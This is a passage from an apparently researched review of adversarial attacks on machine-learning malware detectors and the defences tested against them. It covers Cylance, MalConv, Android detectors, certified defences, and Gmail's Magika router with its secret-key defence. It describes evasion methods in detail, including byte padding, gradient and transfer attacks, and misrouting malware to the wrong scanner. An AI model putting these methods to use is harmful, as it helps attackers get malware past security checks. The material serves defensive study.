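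The test did not cover Cylance's home edition, Smart Antivirus. On 7 September 2019, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on that edition, and it published the list of strings the same day. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this. Both companies may have been right about the business edition, but if Skylight's test was sound, the bypass was not "fully remediated" in every product Cylance sold.

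### Detectors that added content cannot sway

A more thorough defence already existed when Skylight published its attack. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a detector whose malice score can never fall when a feature's value rises. For two files with feature lists x and x′ and a scoring function f, the condition is:

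```
if x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)
```

In the simplified detector above, this would mean dropping the term for harmless traits. The malicious file would then score 3.0 no matter how much text someone added to it.

The condition helps only if attackers can't easily lower the features. Incer and colleagues therefore sorted yes-or-no features by how an attacker could change them. They kept features that are hard to change or easy to change in only one direction. For example, a malware author can easily import another library function, but removing one that the malware uses takes work. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they recorded its absence instead of its presence. They discarded features that an attacker can change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features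 remained.

Ignoring evidence of harmlessness makes a detector less accurate. For example, a remote-support tool might have the same suspicious traits as the malicious file, worth 3.0, along with 25 harmless ones. The ordinary detector scores the tool at 0.5 and lets it through. A monotonic detector scores both files at 3.0, so it must either flag the legitimate tool or miss the malware.

Three studies measured this loss in performance in different ways. Incer and colleagues used about 1.1 million programs and compared detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, used AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month, and measured F1 on apps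 from 2022 to 2024.

| Study | Model | Measure | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Decision trees | Detection rate | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Decision trees | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Neural network | AUC | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Decision trees | F1 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Herzog and colleagues | DeepDrebin | F1 | 37.5 | 13.1 |
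| Herzog and colleagues | MalSets | F1 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Incer and colleagues attribute their loss of about 13 points to the added security, but part of it may come from discarding features, because their ordinary detector used all 200,000.

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, lost about 20% of its F1 score when made monotonic, compared with 37% for the decision trees and 65% for DeepDrebin. It keeps the largest value in each of 200 internal channels instead of adding up the contributions of all features, so further features can raise a channel but never lower it. A final layer without negative weights turns the channels into a score. MalSets also uses every feature of an app, while the other detectors use only a fixed list of 10,000. A monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that has all the same features, among those it uses,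 and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% when the detector uses every feature.

Herzog and colleagues tried five attacks, all of which added benign code. None of them got a detected app past any monotonic detector. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the model, succeeded more than 95% of the time against all but one of the ordinary detectors.

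A vendor can also run an ordinary detector alongside a monotonic one and flag a file if either one does. Incer and colleagues built such a combination, which caught 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic detector caught 56%, and an attacker could not evade it with the changes the researchers considered easy. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so that malware could still be altered to evade detection.

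Microsoft had added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, before Skylight's attack, and ran them alongside its ordinary models. The monotonic models caught less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model had stopped. Microsoft wrote that these models were key to preventing attacks like the one with the game text. It also ran them on its own servers, so it could watch any attempt by attackers to test files against them.

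The guarantee holds only if its assumptions about what attackers can change are correct. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors can't obtain a trusted signature, and accepted only signers with a long clean record. Microsoft describes criminals who posed as legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates, and its monotonic models don't use certificates.

Adding material to a file can also lower some features, such as the proportion of its text made up of a certain character. Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotonic neural network on a standard feature set that includes such proportions, and ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files. The network withstood all eight on 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. When the networks used 40 features chosen because they are hard for an attacker to reduce, both withstood every attack. The ordinary network was much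 more accurate, but it had no guarantee against attacks outside the test.

Even with suitable features, a monotonic detector does not stop an attacker who removes or disguises the suspicious parts of a program. Herzog and colleagues do not test such changes, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

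## Research malware detectors and the attempts to harden them

Academic researchers got malware past a neural network by adding harmless material to files a year before Skylight did. In 2018, several groups tried this on MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes. Academics mostly attack models that no customer relies on, but they publish their methods, data and sometimes failures, so their work gives better evidence than any vendor's about which defences help.

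### MalConv and the first attacks on it

MalConv dates from 2017, and researchers have kept using it to try out attacks and defences. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, describe how it reaches a verdict:

1. MalConv takes the first 2 MB of a file and fills up shorter files with a padding symbol.
2. It replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers that it learned in training.
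3. It cuts the result into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to every window. Each filter responds strongly to some pattern of bytes.
4. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the file.
5. Its last layer turns these 128 numbers into a verdict.

MalConv had a reported AUC of 98.2% when tested on about 77,000 files. But attackers can exploit step 4. A file of the maximum length has about 4,195 windows, of which at most 128 affect the verdict, and their position makes no difference. If an attacker adds a window that triggers a filter more strongly than anything in the original file, the new window's value replaces the original value as that filter's output.

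Added windows can raise the 128 numbers but rarely lower them. The attack therefore works only because the last layer has negative weights, which make some strong responses count towards a harmless verdict. The monotonic version of MalSets, described earlier, avoids this because its last layer has no such weights.

In *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) trained a MalConv network on about 18,000 files, and it classified 97% of the test files correctly. They then added fewer than 1,000 bytes to each malicious file, in places where the bytes never run, and used the network's gradients to adjust them until the network classified the file as benign. About 99% of the files evaded detection, and their recorded behaviour was unchanged. A block of bytes made for one file also worked in another file 75% of the time.

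The training data may have made this network unusually easy to fool. The malicious files came from a collection that leaves out the file header, while the benign ones came from a fresh Windows installation and presumably had their headers. The network could have learned to associate headers with harmless files.

Suciu and colleagues, two of whom worked at the security company FireEye, tested MalConv on a much larger scale. They compared networks trained on three collections of files and tried to get 400 malicious files past each network by adding up to 10,000 bytes. The table shows the share of malicious files that got past each network with 10,000 bytes added.

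| Files in the training set | Random bytes | Bytes copied from benign files | Bytes chosen with one gradient calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was the easiest to evade with gradients. Suciu and colleagues think that more data teaches a network longer patterns of bytes, which makes a single gradient calculation more useful to the attacker. The smallest network's 1% evasion rate does not show that it was robust, because a weak attack can fail even against a weak detector. That network classified only 73% of unaltered files correctly, and Kreuk and colleagues, who also had a small training set, evaded their network almost every time by recalculating the gradients many times.

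Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce another group's earlier gradient attack, but none of their altered files evaded detection, although their version of the network handled padding differently. In transfer attacks between the two larger networks, at most two of the 400 files evaded detection.

### From a list of features to a working program

The attacks on MalConv changed actual files. In many other studies, researchers change only the list of features that a detector computes from a file, and count an evasion when the detector classifies the new list as benign. But an attacker can't run a list of features, and there is no general way to turn an arbitrary list of Drebin's ones and zeros back into an Android app. The new list may also describe a harmless app. For example, this happens if the malware makes its money by sending text messages and the attacker changes the entry for "requests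 permission to send text messages" from one to zero.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that an attack on real programs has to meet:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker needs edits that software can carry out automatically. Some attackers can only add code, for instance, and can't remove any.
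- **Preserved semantics.** The variant must still do what the original did. No procedure can check this for all programs, so the researchers define it as passing a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The variant must look like a genuine program to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edits must survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

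An earlier attack shows why the last constraint matters. It added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by deleting any permissions the app didn't use.

Even with permitted edits, attackers rarely get exactly the features they planned. To add a function call, they must also supply valid inputs for it and import the libraries it depends on, and these change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features:

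```
features of the variant = x + δ + η

x = features of the original program
δ = changes the attacker wanted
η = side-effect features
```

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores 2.0, and the attacker finds a benign feature with a weight of −2.5, which should lower the score to −0.5. The code that carries this feature also needs a library with a weight of 0.8, so the finished app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. In another malicious app that also scores 2.0 but already contains the library, the same code would add no side effects and the attack would succeed.

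Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working variant of a program can evade a detector only if some permitted feature list also evades it. The converse requires a strong assumption, that the attacker can produce a working variant whose features exactly match any permitted list. Tests on feature lists can therefore make a detector look easier to evade than it is, provided that the permitted lists include those of every variant a real attacker could produce.

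The four constraints make attacks harder to build, but they did not protect Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four by copying working code from benign apps into malicious ones. The added code never runs, but that is hard to establish by static analysis. They tested the attack on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features.

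In a study of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, Drebin caught 5,330 of 5,952 unaltered malicious test apps, or 90%. Sec-SVM, its hardened version, caught 4,108, or 69%, so hardening lowered recall on unaltered malware by 21 points. The attack then got every app it could build past both detectors, usually in less than 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this did not make the finished apps much more unusual.

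The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the researchers' code-analysis tool crashed, and it is for an attacker who knows the model completely. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but did not test everything the apps could do. They inferred that the results were plausible because the changes used real code, and did not ask analysts to judge them.

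### Training on evasive variants

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from evasive variants labelled as malicious. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports tests of four defences against twelve attacks. Most of the defences borrowed from image recognition did little for malware detectors, but adversarial training was an exception. A common form of it gives the original files and the variants equal weight:

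```
training loss = 1/2 × loss on the original file
              + 1/2 × loss on the worst variant found
```

Since nobody can find the true worst variant, developers run an attack and train on whatever it finds. The detector changes as it learns, so they have to keep running the attack throughout training.

Adversarial training used to be impractical for detectors that read raw bytes. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues calculated that one pass through their training data would take about 31 years with an existing attack that averaged 74 minutes per file. They reduced this to between one and ten days by shortening the attacks, removing some wasteful computation and running more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers.

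Lucas and colleagues trained versions of MalConv against three kinds of attack and tested them on 100 malicious files, with an attacker who knew each model's parameters. The first attack rewrites instructions in place. The second moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. The third, by Kreuk and colleagues, adds bytes that never run. The table shows the attack success rates, using the best result for training on a single kind of attack.

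| Kind of change | No adversarial training | Trained on random edits of this kind | Trained on guided attacks of this kind | Trained on all three guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 78% | 5% | 14% |
| Rewriting in place | 26% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% | 21% |

Training on random edits barely helped. By contrast, Risse and Böhme found that training vulnerability detectors on a kind of edit recovered most of the accuracy lost to it, but they chose their test edits without looking at the model's output. Here the attacker searched for edits that made the model give the wrong answer, and only training on the results of such a search made the model resistant to them.

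Adversarial training did not lower detection of unaltered malware much. With the threshold set so that one benign file in 1,000 caused a false alarm, the original network caught 96% of unaltered malware. Training on either attack that alters code lowered this to about 95%, and training on all three attacks lowered it to 91%. An earlier defence, which randomly hid a quarter of each program's executable bytes, had lowered it to 56%, and the code-moving attack still succeeded 65% of the time against it.

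When Lucas and colleagues included stronger versions of the byte-adding attack in training, clean recall fell to 17%. But they found that training on weak attacks gives some protection against stronger ones of the same kind. Training on variants with 1% added to the file size made the network resistant to additions of up to 5%.

The training gave less protection against other kinds of change. Lucas and colleagues tested the network trained on all three attacks against a separate set of edits, mostly to the file's structure. It identified 49% of these variants correctly, compared with 23% for the original network. Five of the seven kinds of edit occasionally broke the file, which makes them less useful to attackers. Training also still took a lot of computing time, a problem Lucas, Lin and colleagues addressed in a later paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours,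 not Months*.

A cheaper approach is to train on altered feature lists, which takes no work on real programs. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested whether this protects a detector against real altered apps. They retrained three Android detectors on two feature-list attacks, and separately on attacks that modify the app itself. Then they measured how many of 100 altered malicious apps each version caught. Some of the results were:

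| Detector | Change to the real app | No retraining | Retrained on feature lists (better of two) | Retrained on the same real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Hiding function calls and text | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Drebin | Permission requests | 42% | 55% | 88% |
| Drebin features, neural network | Permission requests | 61% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | Structure of the code | 0% | 0% | 96% |

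MaMaDroid classifies an app by how often one group of its functions calls another. The feature-list attacks changed randomly chosen entries, while restructuring an app's code shifts values between entries in patterns that random changes don't produce. Retraining on the random changes therefore didn't help the detector. In one case, retraining on the other feature-list attack lowered the neural network's detection rate for apps with changed permission requests from 61% to 50%.

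The last column shows the best that retraining could achieve, because Berger and colleagues trained and tested those versions on the same attack. With only 100 apps, differences of a few points could be chance, but the 96-point gap for MaMaDroid is too large for that. Adversarial training can work well, but developers have to guess what kind of change attackers will make and be able to produce real examples of it.

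### Features that are hard to change

Developers can also keep features that attackers can easily change out of the model. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a detector for malicious PDF files that relied heavily on whether a file contained font data, which has no bearing on whether the file is malicious. An attack that altered PDFs by trial and error exposed this. Such features are easy to exploit, but also easy to remove once somebody has noticed them.

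ERDALT, the 2025 framework by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, applies the same idea more systematically. Its networks withstood every attack in the test when they used only 40 features that attackers find hard to reduce. Sec-SVM's approach was weaker. It kept the features that attackers could change and only made the detector depend less on each one, which did not help once a single piece of copied code could change many of them together.

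It is difficult to tell which features are hard for attackers to change. Berger and colleagues found ways to alter apps' permission requests that left Drebin detecting only 42% of the apps, even though permissions seem hard to change because malware needs them to do things like read a victim's messages.

### Combining dissimilar models

A second model that works differently might still catch a malware variant that fools the first. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a detector built on this principle, which won the Android malware competition at the 2025 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. Detectors had to keep false alarms at or below 1% to qualify. One part of the competition used altered feature lists and another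 used altered apps that still worked, with up to 100 features changed in each case.

Most combined detectors average the scores of their models, which gives an attacker a single number to push down. DeepTrust applies its models in sequence instead. It contains two networks with the same structure but different adversarial training, one strong and one weak:

1. If the strongly trained network scores the app at 0.78 or more, DeepTrust flags it.
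2. Otherwise, if the weakly trained network scores it at 0.5 or more, DeepTrust flags it.
3. Otherwise, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines whether the second network's benign verdict stands.
4. If that verdict does not stand, the first network decides after all, with a threshold of 0.5.

An evasive app therefore has to get low scores from both networks. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the attacker also can't tell which network produced a given score, so a change that helped against one may hurt against the other. They found that robustness improved as the networks' internal representations of the data became less alike.

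DeepTrust detected up to 266% more malware than the next-best entry under feature-list attacks, and up to 217% more when the attackers altered real apps. These figures are relative. Because no detector can catch more than 100% of malware, the runner-up caught at most 27% where the margin was 266%. DeepTrust also caught the most unaltered malware.

The attackers in the competition did not know how DeepTrust worked internally. In the feature-list tests, they could query it without limit and see its scores, but not which network had produced them. An attacker with the full model would know this and could search for a variant that evades both networks at once. The competition results do not measure how well DeepTrust would do against such an attacker.

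### Testing the defences again

A defence that seems strong can fail against an attack that accounts for it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested eight Android detectors, one of them undefended, against an attacker who knew everything about them. They suspected that earlier tests had used poorly adapted attacks. Gradient methods produce fractional changes, such as raising a feature from 0 to 0.3, but an app either has a feature or lacks it. Earlier researchers had rounded the fractions to 0 or 1, which can erase most of an attack.

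Jafari and Shameli-Sendi devised a way to round the most useful changes first. On PAD-SMA, the most robust of the eight detectors, this rounding method alone raised the success rate of one existing attack from 8% to 37%. They also built an attack for yes-or-no features.

The earlier evaluation of PAD-SMA used 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. The new attack succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit. The attack's design accounts for only part of this increase, because an older gradient method also reached 80% when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran it. The earlier evaluators had probably not tuned their attacks to the defence.

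Four of the other detectors had a second model meant to recognise altered inputs. The new attack fooled the detector and this second model at once more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes, and every time with 20. Two adversarially trained detectors resisted small changes better, but when there was no limit on changes, the attack succeeded against them 97% and 99% of the time.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature lists and used an approximate method from earlier work to relate them to real apps, so the success rates for working malware could be lower. Still, the earlier test of PAD-SMA overstated its robustness even on the test's own terms.

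### What a certificate covers

Mathematical proof can break this cycle, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The monotonic detectors described earlier are proven robust to any amount of added material, but not to removals. *RS-Del*, by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), provides a guarantee against every kind of edit, but only up to a fixed number of bytes.

RS-Del makes many copies of a file and deletes most of the bytes from each at random. A network such as MalConv classifies what is left of each copy, and the majority decides. Let p be the probability of deleting any given byte, and s the probability that the network labels a random copy of the original file malicious. Suppose an attacker changes r bytes. With probability p^r, the deletions remove every changed byte, and the copy is one that the original file could equally have produced. This gives a lower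 bound:

```
probability of a malicious label after the change ≥ s - (1 - p^r)
```

The file keeps its malicious verdict as long as the right-hand side is above one half, whatever the r changes are. The same bound holds if the attacker inserts or deletes bytes. With p = 0.995, the network receives about one byte in 200. If it labels nearly every copy malicious, the guarantee covers up to 138 changed bytes. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of test files the verdict was correct and provably no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it.

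An attacker can change more bytes than the certificate covers. Kreuk and colleagues added up to 999 bytes, Suciu and colleagues added up to 10,000, and the 5% limit in the tests by Lucas and colleagues allows about 26,000 bytes in a 512 KB file. The certificate remains true, but it does not guarantee detection after changes this large. The detector might still classify a variant with 10,000 added bytes as malicious.

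Raising the limit is difficult because p^r shrinks quickly as r grows. To cover 5,000 bytes by this argument, RS-Del would have to delete all but about one byte in 7,200. The network would then receive fewer than 300 bytes of a 2 MB file, which is probably too little to recognise malware.

The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because a malware author can easily add a megabyte of inactive data. Rewriting the active code is much harder. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, the attack that rewrote instructions in place could change any number of bytes, but it could use only four types of edit, and many bytes had no equivalent replacement. It succeeded 26% of the time against the ordinary network, compared with 84% for adding bytes. Researchers found a similar limit on equivalent rewrites in 2026 when they tried eight behaviour-preserving transformations on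 six binary-similarity models, which judge whether two pieces of compiled code match.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) put the main objection to this research in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Malware authors have older methods that take less effort, such as packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program's code so that the program unpacks itself only when it runs. A static detector can then examine little of the original code, and packing requires no knowledge of machine learning. Pierazzi, whose own attack relied on a model's weights, co-wrote the paper.

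Some of the results above support the objection. Transfer attacks between Suciu and colleagues' networks almost never worked, so gradients from a substitute model would have helped little. Skylight had nearly full access to Cylance's model but evaded it by copying text from a game. Berger and colleagues assumed that attackers knew only which features a detector used, yet all of the attackers' restructured apps got past MaMaDroid.

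But packing also has drawbacks. Pierazzi and colleagues reply that large-scale obfuscation can make files look suspicious, and Lucas and colleagues report that neural networks can be good at recognising packed malware. Suciu and colleagues see optimised attacks as an alternative to packing. An attack also needs to be developed only once if someone turns it into a tool. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack usually took less than two minutes per app, and they think criminals could realistically sell such attacks as a service. However, their attack needs the detector's weights, which a customer would not normally have.

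Developers who own a model can also use its gradients to find weaknesses quickly, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did with PAD-SMA. A good result in such a test doesn't show that the detector can handle packing or restructured code, which need separate tests. Optimised attacks are sometimes easier than the alternatives, as one was against Gmail's file-type classifier.

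## Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail scans attachments for malware before delivering them. It chooses a scanner for each file partly by using Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a few bytes made Magika misidentify a file, which could send malware to a scanner built for something else. The ten researchers all worked at Google or Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission in advance. The researchers also tested several defences, one of which Gmail adopted.

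### How Gmail chooses a scanner

The process has three stages:

1. A fast scanner looks for signatures of known malware.
2. If it finds none, a router identifies the file's type. Gmail uses Magika for this, along with older tools that follow handwritten rules.
3. A scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs, examines the file more thoroughly.

Specialised scanners catch malware that general ones miss. PortSwigger's *Detection rate of adversarial attacks rises by 150%* describes a Google scanner, launched in 2019, that has a separate analyser for each type of document. The scanner increased Gmail's daily detection of Office files with malicious scripts by 10%.

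But these scanners are too slow to run on every file. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report in *Magika* that Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week, and that Magika takes about 5.8 milliseconds per file. At that speed, 100 billion files a week would keep about 950 processor cores busy. A specialised scanner that took one second per file would need about 165,000 cores to process the same number.

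Routing saves this work but gives attackers an easier way to evade detection. To evade a good PDF scanner directly, a malware author has to disguise the malicious content, usually without being able to study the scanner. But if the router labels the PDF as a Windows program, the file goes instead to the scanner for Windows programs, which checks for signs of malice that a PDF is unlikely to contain. The attacker therefore only has to make the router, a much simpler model, mislabel the file.

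Magika is especially exposed to evasion because it reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker can leave the rest of the file unchanged, possibly including all of the malicious code. Five changed bytes are about 0.3% of what Magika reads, but only a millionth of a 5 MB file. Fratantonio and colleagues considered reading more, but chose a fixed amount to keep the time per file constant, even for files larger than 100 MB.

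Routing files by type was a weak point long before Google used a neural network for it. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* reported 45 ways to make scanners misjudge a file's type or structure. These methods got simple, well-known viruses past all 36 antivirus scanners tested. Three of them also worked against Gmail's scanner at the time.

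Criminals and state-backed groups have exploited the same weakness with polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once and can be built without machine learning. A router that recognises only the harmless format may send the file to the wrong scanner. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched published reports of attacks and found 15 that used polyglots. They also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots, probably because they misidentified the files.

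Going back to handwritten rules would not solve the problem. Fratantonio and colleagues show that adding spaces can be enough to change the output of the standard rule-based tool. Magika's average F1 score on ordinary files is 99%, while the best older tool reached 88% on the file types it supported. According to Google's 2024 announcement, Magika sent 11% more files to specialised document scanners.

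Fratantonio and colleagues warned in their paper that attackers might evade Magika and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail used it anyway because it was more accurate on many important file types. Using Magika probably reduced Gmail's average error, but its worst-case error was still very high.

### How many bytes the attack needed

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika with full knowledge of its parameters. A real attacker could have had the same knowledge, because Gmail was running the model that Google had published. They adapted a method for finding text that bypasses language models' safety training, and used Magika's gradients to choose which bytes to change.

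The first test did not require the altered files to still open. It used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. Changing one or two bytes made Magika misclassify more than half of them. Changing five bytes worked on about 90%, and changing ten worked on nearly all.

Nasr and colleagues describe these files as malicious, but most were probably harmless. They came from Magika's test set. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected files for it from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploads with many antivirus products, they left out any that a product had flagged. This may not matter much, since a file's type depends on its format rather than on whether it does harm. But malware authors often use unusual file structures, and Magika's training data contained few of them.

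In their second test, Nasr and colleagues required that the files stay valid. They changed only bytes that the programs opening the files ignore, and tried this on seven common formats, including PDF, Office documents and JavaScript. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of bytes, it always succeeded. The only files for which they confirmed that malware still worked after the changes were those in their Gmail test.

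A wrong label does not always help the attacker. If Magika mistakes a Word document for a spreadsheet, for example, Gmail may still send it to a scanner for Office files. The tests counted every wrong label, so the share of files that would have reached an unsuitable scanner is probably lower.

The number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort here, as it was for RS-Del's certificate. Researchers who attack image classifiers limit the number of changed pixels so that a person still sees the original picture, but nobody judges malware by looking at its bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file, so changing 50 bytes instead of 13 would take an attacker little extra effort.

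Nasr and colleagues still use the byte count because it lets them compare defences. If an attack needs five bytes against one model and 50 against another, the second model is harder to fool with that method.

### The test on Gmail

Nasr and colleagues tested whether misrouting could get malware through all of Gmail's checks by sending an altered malicious PDF between two of their own accounts. Gmail delivered it, which shows that the attack was possible under certain conditions, several of which favoured the attacker.

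First, the researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners failed to detect, so the signature check would not stop it. A criminal with newly written malware would have the same advantage, but someone reusing well-known malware would not.

Gmail also has file-name rules that block some attachments outright and appear to send others directly to the right scanner, regardless of how Magika classifies them. The researchers had to prepare the PDF to avoid these rules and get past the older type-identification tools. This preparation could prevent a recipient's computer from opening the file normally. The file opened on the version of Linux they tested, but on other systems an attacker might have to persuade the recipient to help open it.

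Nasr and colleagues describe only one such file, so their test gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole, and the 90% figures apply to Magika alone. They also do not say whether Gmail had blocked the same PDF before they changed the bytes that Magika reads, so it is hard to tell how much the misrouting contributed to the PDF's delivery.

Nasr and colleagues present the attack as an exception to the argument that real attackers have easier methods than optimisation. Getting past a small, published router does seem easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. But the attack may not need gradients. In an appendix, they consider attackers who try random changes and keep whichever works best.

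### Private models and the attackers' substitutes

The simplest response to the attack was to stop using the published model. Nasr and colleagues tested several private versions of Magika against an attacker who knew how Google had trained them but did not have their parameters. This attacker could collect similar files, train substitute models and use them to build transfer attacks. Nobody knows how to make a neural network immune to such attacks, so the aim was to make Magika stronger than some other part of Gmail's defences.

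Retraining Magika from a different random starting point gives it new parameters. An attacker with one substitute model succeeded only 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with at least 90% for an attacker who had the target model itself. Still, attacks transferred from the substitute to the target far better than they did between the malware detectors of Suciu and colleagues, probably because the substitute was trained on data similar to the target's.

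The attacker can do better by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fool all of them. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 different changes fool the first substitute. Thirty of them exploit a weakness that every such model shares, and the other 70 exploit quirks of that substitute and have a 10% chance of fooling any other model. About 37 of the 100 would fool the target. If the attacker keeps only the changes that also fool two more substitutes, the 30 shared ones remain, along with fewer than one of the others on average, so nearly all of the remaining changes would fool the target.

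Nasr and colleagues likewise found that the success rate approached that of a direct attack as the attacker trained more substitutes. Giving the private model a different architecture made attacks harder to transfer, but attackers could respond by training substitutes with various architectures.

They also tried hiding which parts of a file the private model reads. The model still read 1,536 bytes, but Google shifted their positions by up to a few hundred bytes. This worked well against an attacker with a single substitute model, but training up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions raised the attack's success rate above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files to the target and observe its verdicts narrowed down the positions and needed fewer substitutes.

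Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days on one graphics card to train the original Magika. If each substitute took as long, training 4,096 of them would take about 77 years on a single card. A large organisation could spread the work over thousands of cards, but few criminals could afford to. Simple retraining was a weaker defence because far fewer substitutes were enough to defeat it.

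Adversarial training helped only against small changes and made the model less accurate. Nasr and colleagues trained private versions on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. The attack's success rate rose to nearly 100% once it changed more bytes than the training had covered. Malware detectors trained by Lucas and colleagues had resisted larger changes better. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten altered bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. For a service that handles hundreds of billions of files a week, a two-point rise in the error rate would mean billions more wrong labels each week.

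Another defence changes the published model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that keep a large image classifier on their servers and release a smaller version for phones. With the small model in hand, attackers needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed further training for the small model before its release, using this objective:

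```
loss of the public model = classification error
                         + λ × similarity to the private model's gradients
```

The second term penalises the public model if its gradients point in the same direction as the private model's, because an attacker can use those gradients to choose which changes to make. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. When Nasr and colleagues applied the method to Magika, the public model remained accurate and attacks built on it transferred less often. But the attack became effective again when attackers trained enough substitute models of their own in the same way. The method must also be applied before the model is published, since a company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

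### A secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method that mixes data according to a secret key. The defence works as follows:

1. Google chooses a secret key.
2. It takes the same 1,536 bytes of each file as before and divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. It applies one round of AES to each block. Ordinary AES encryption uses at least ten rounds.
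4. It trains the private model on the scrambled blocks, and scrambles every incoming file in the same way before classifying it.

The private model can still learn to identify file types because the scrambling is consistent. If two PDFs have an identical block in the same place, their scrambled blocks are identical too. But the patterns it learns differ from those learned by a model that reads ordinary bytes or one trained with another key. An attacker who does not know the key can't work out how changing a byte will alter the private model's input.

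Only one round of AES is practical. In standard AES, changing one byte affects up to four bytes of its block after one round and up to all 16 after two. Further rounds make similar blocks look unrelated, so the model loses the partial matches it needs to recognise a format. Nasr and colleagues report that accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds. A single round is too weak to keep messages secret, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled data.

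In a test of the defence, an attacker had 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even with 50 changed bytes, only about 20% of attempts succeeded against the private model. Some of these successes may not have been due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes misclassifications.

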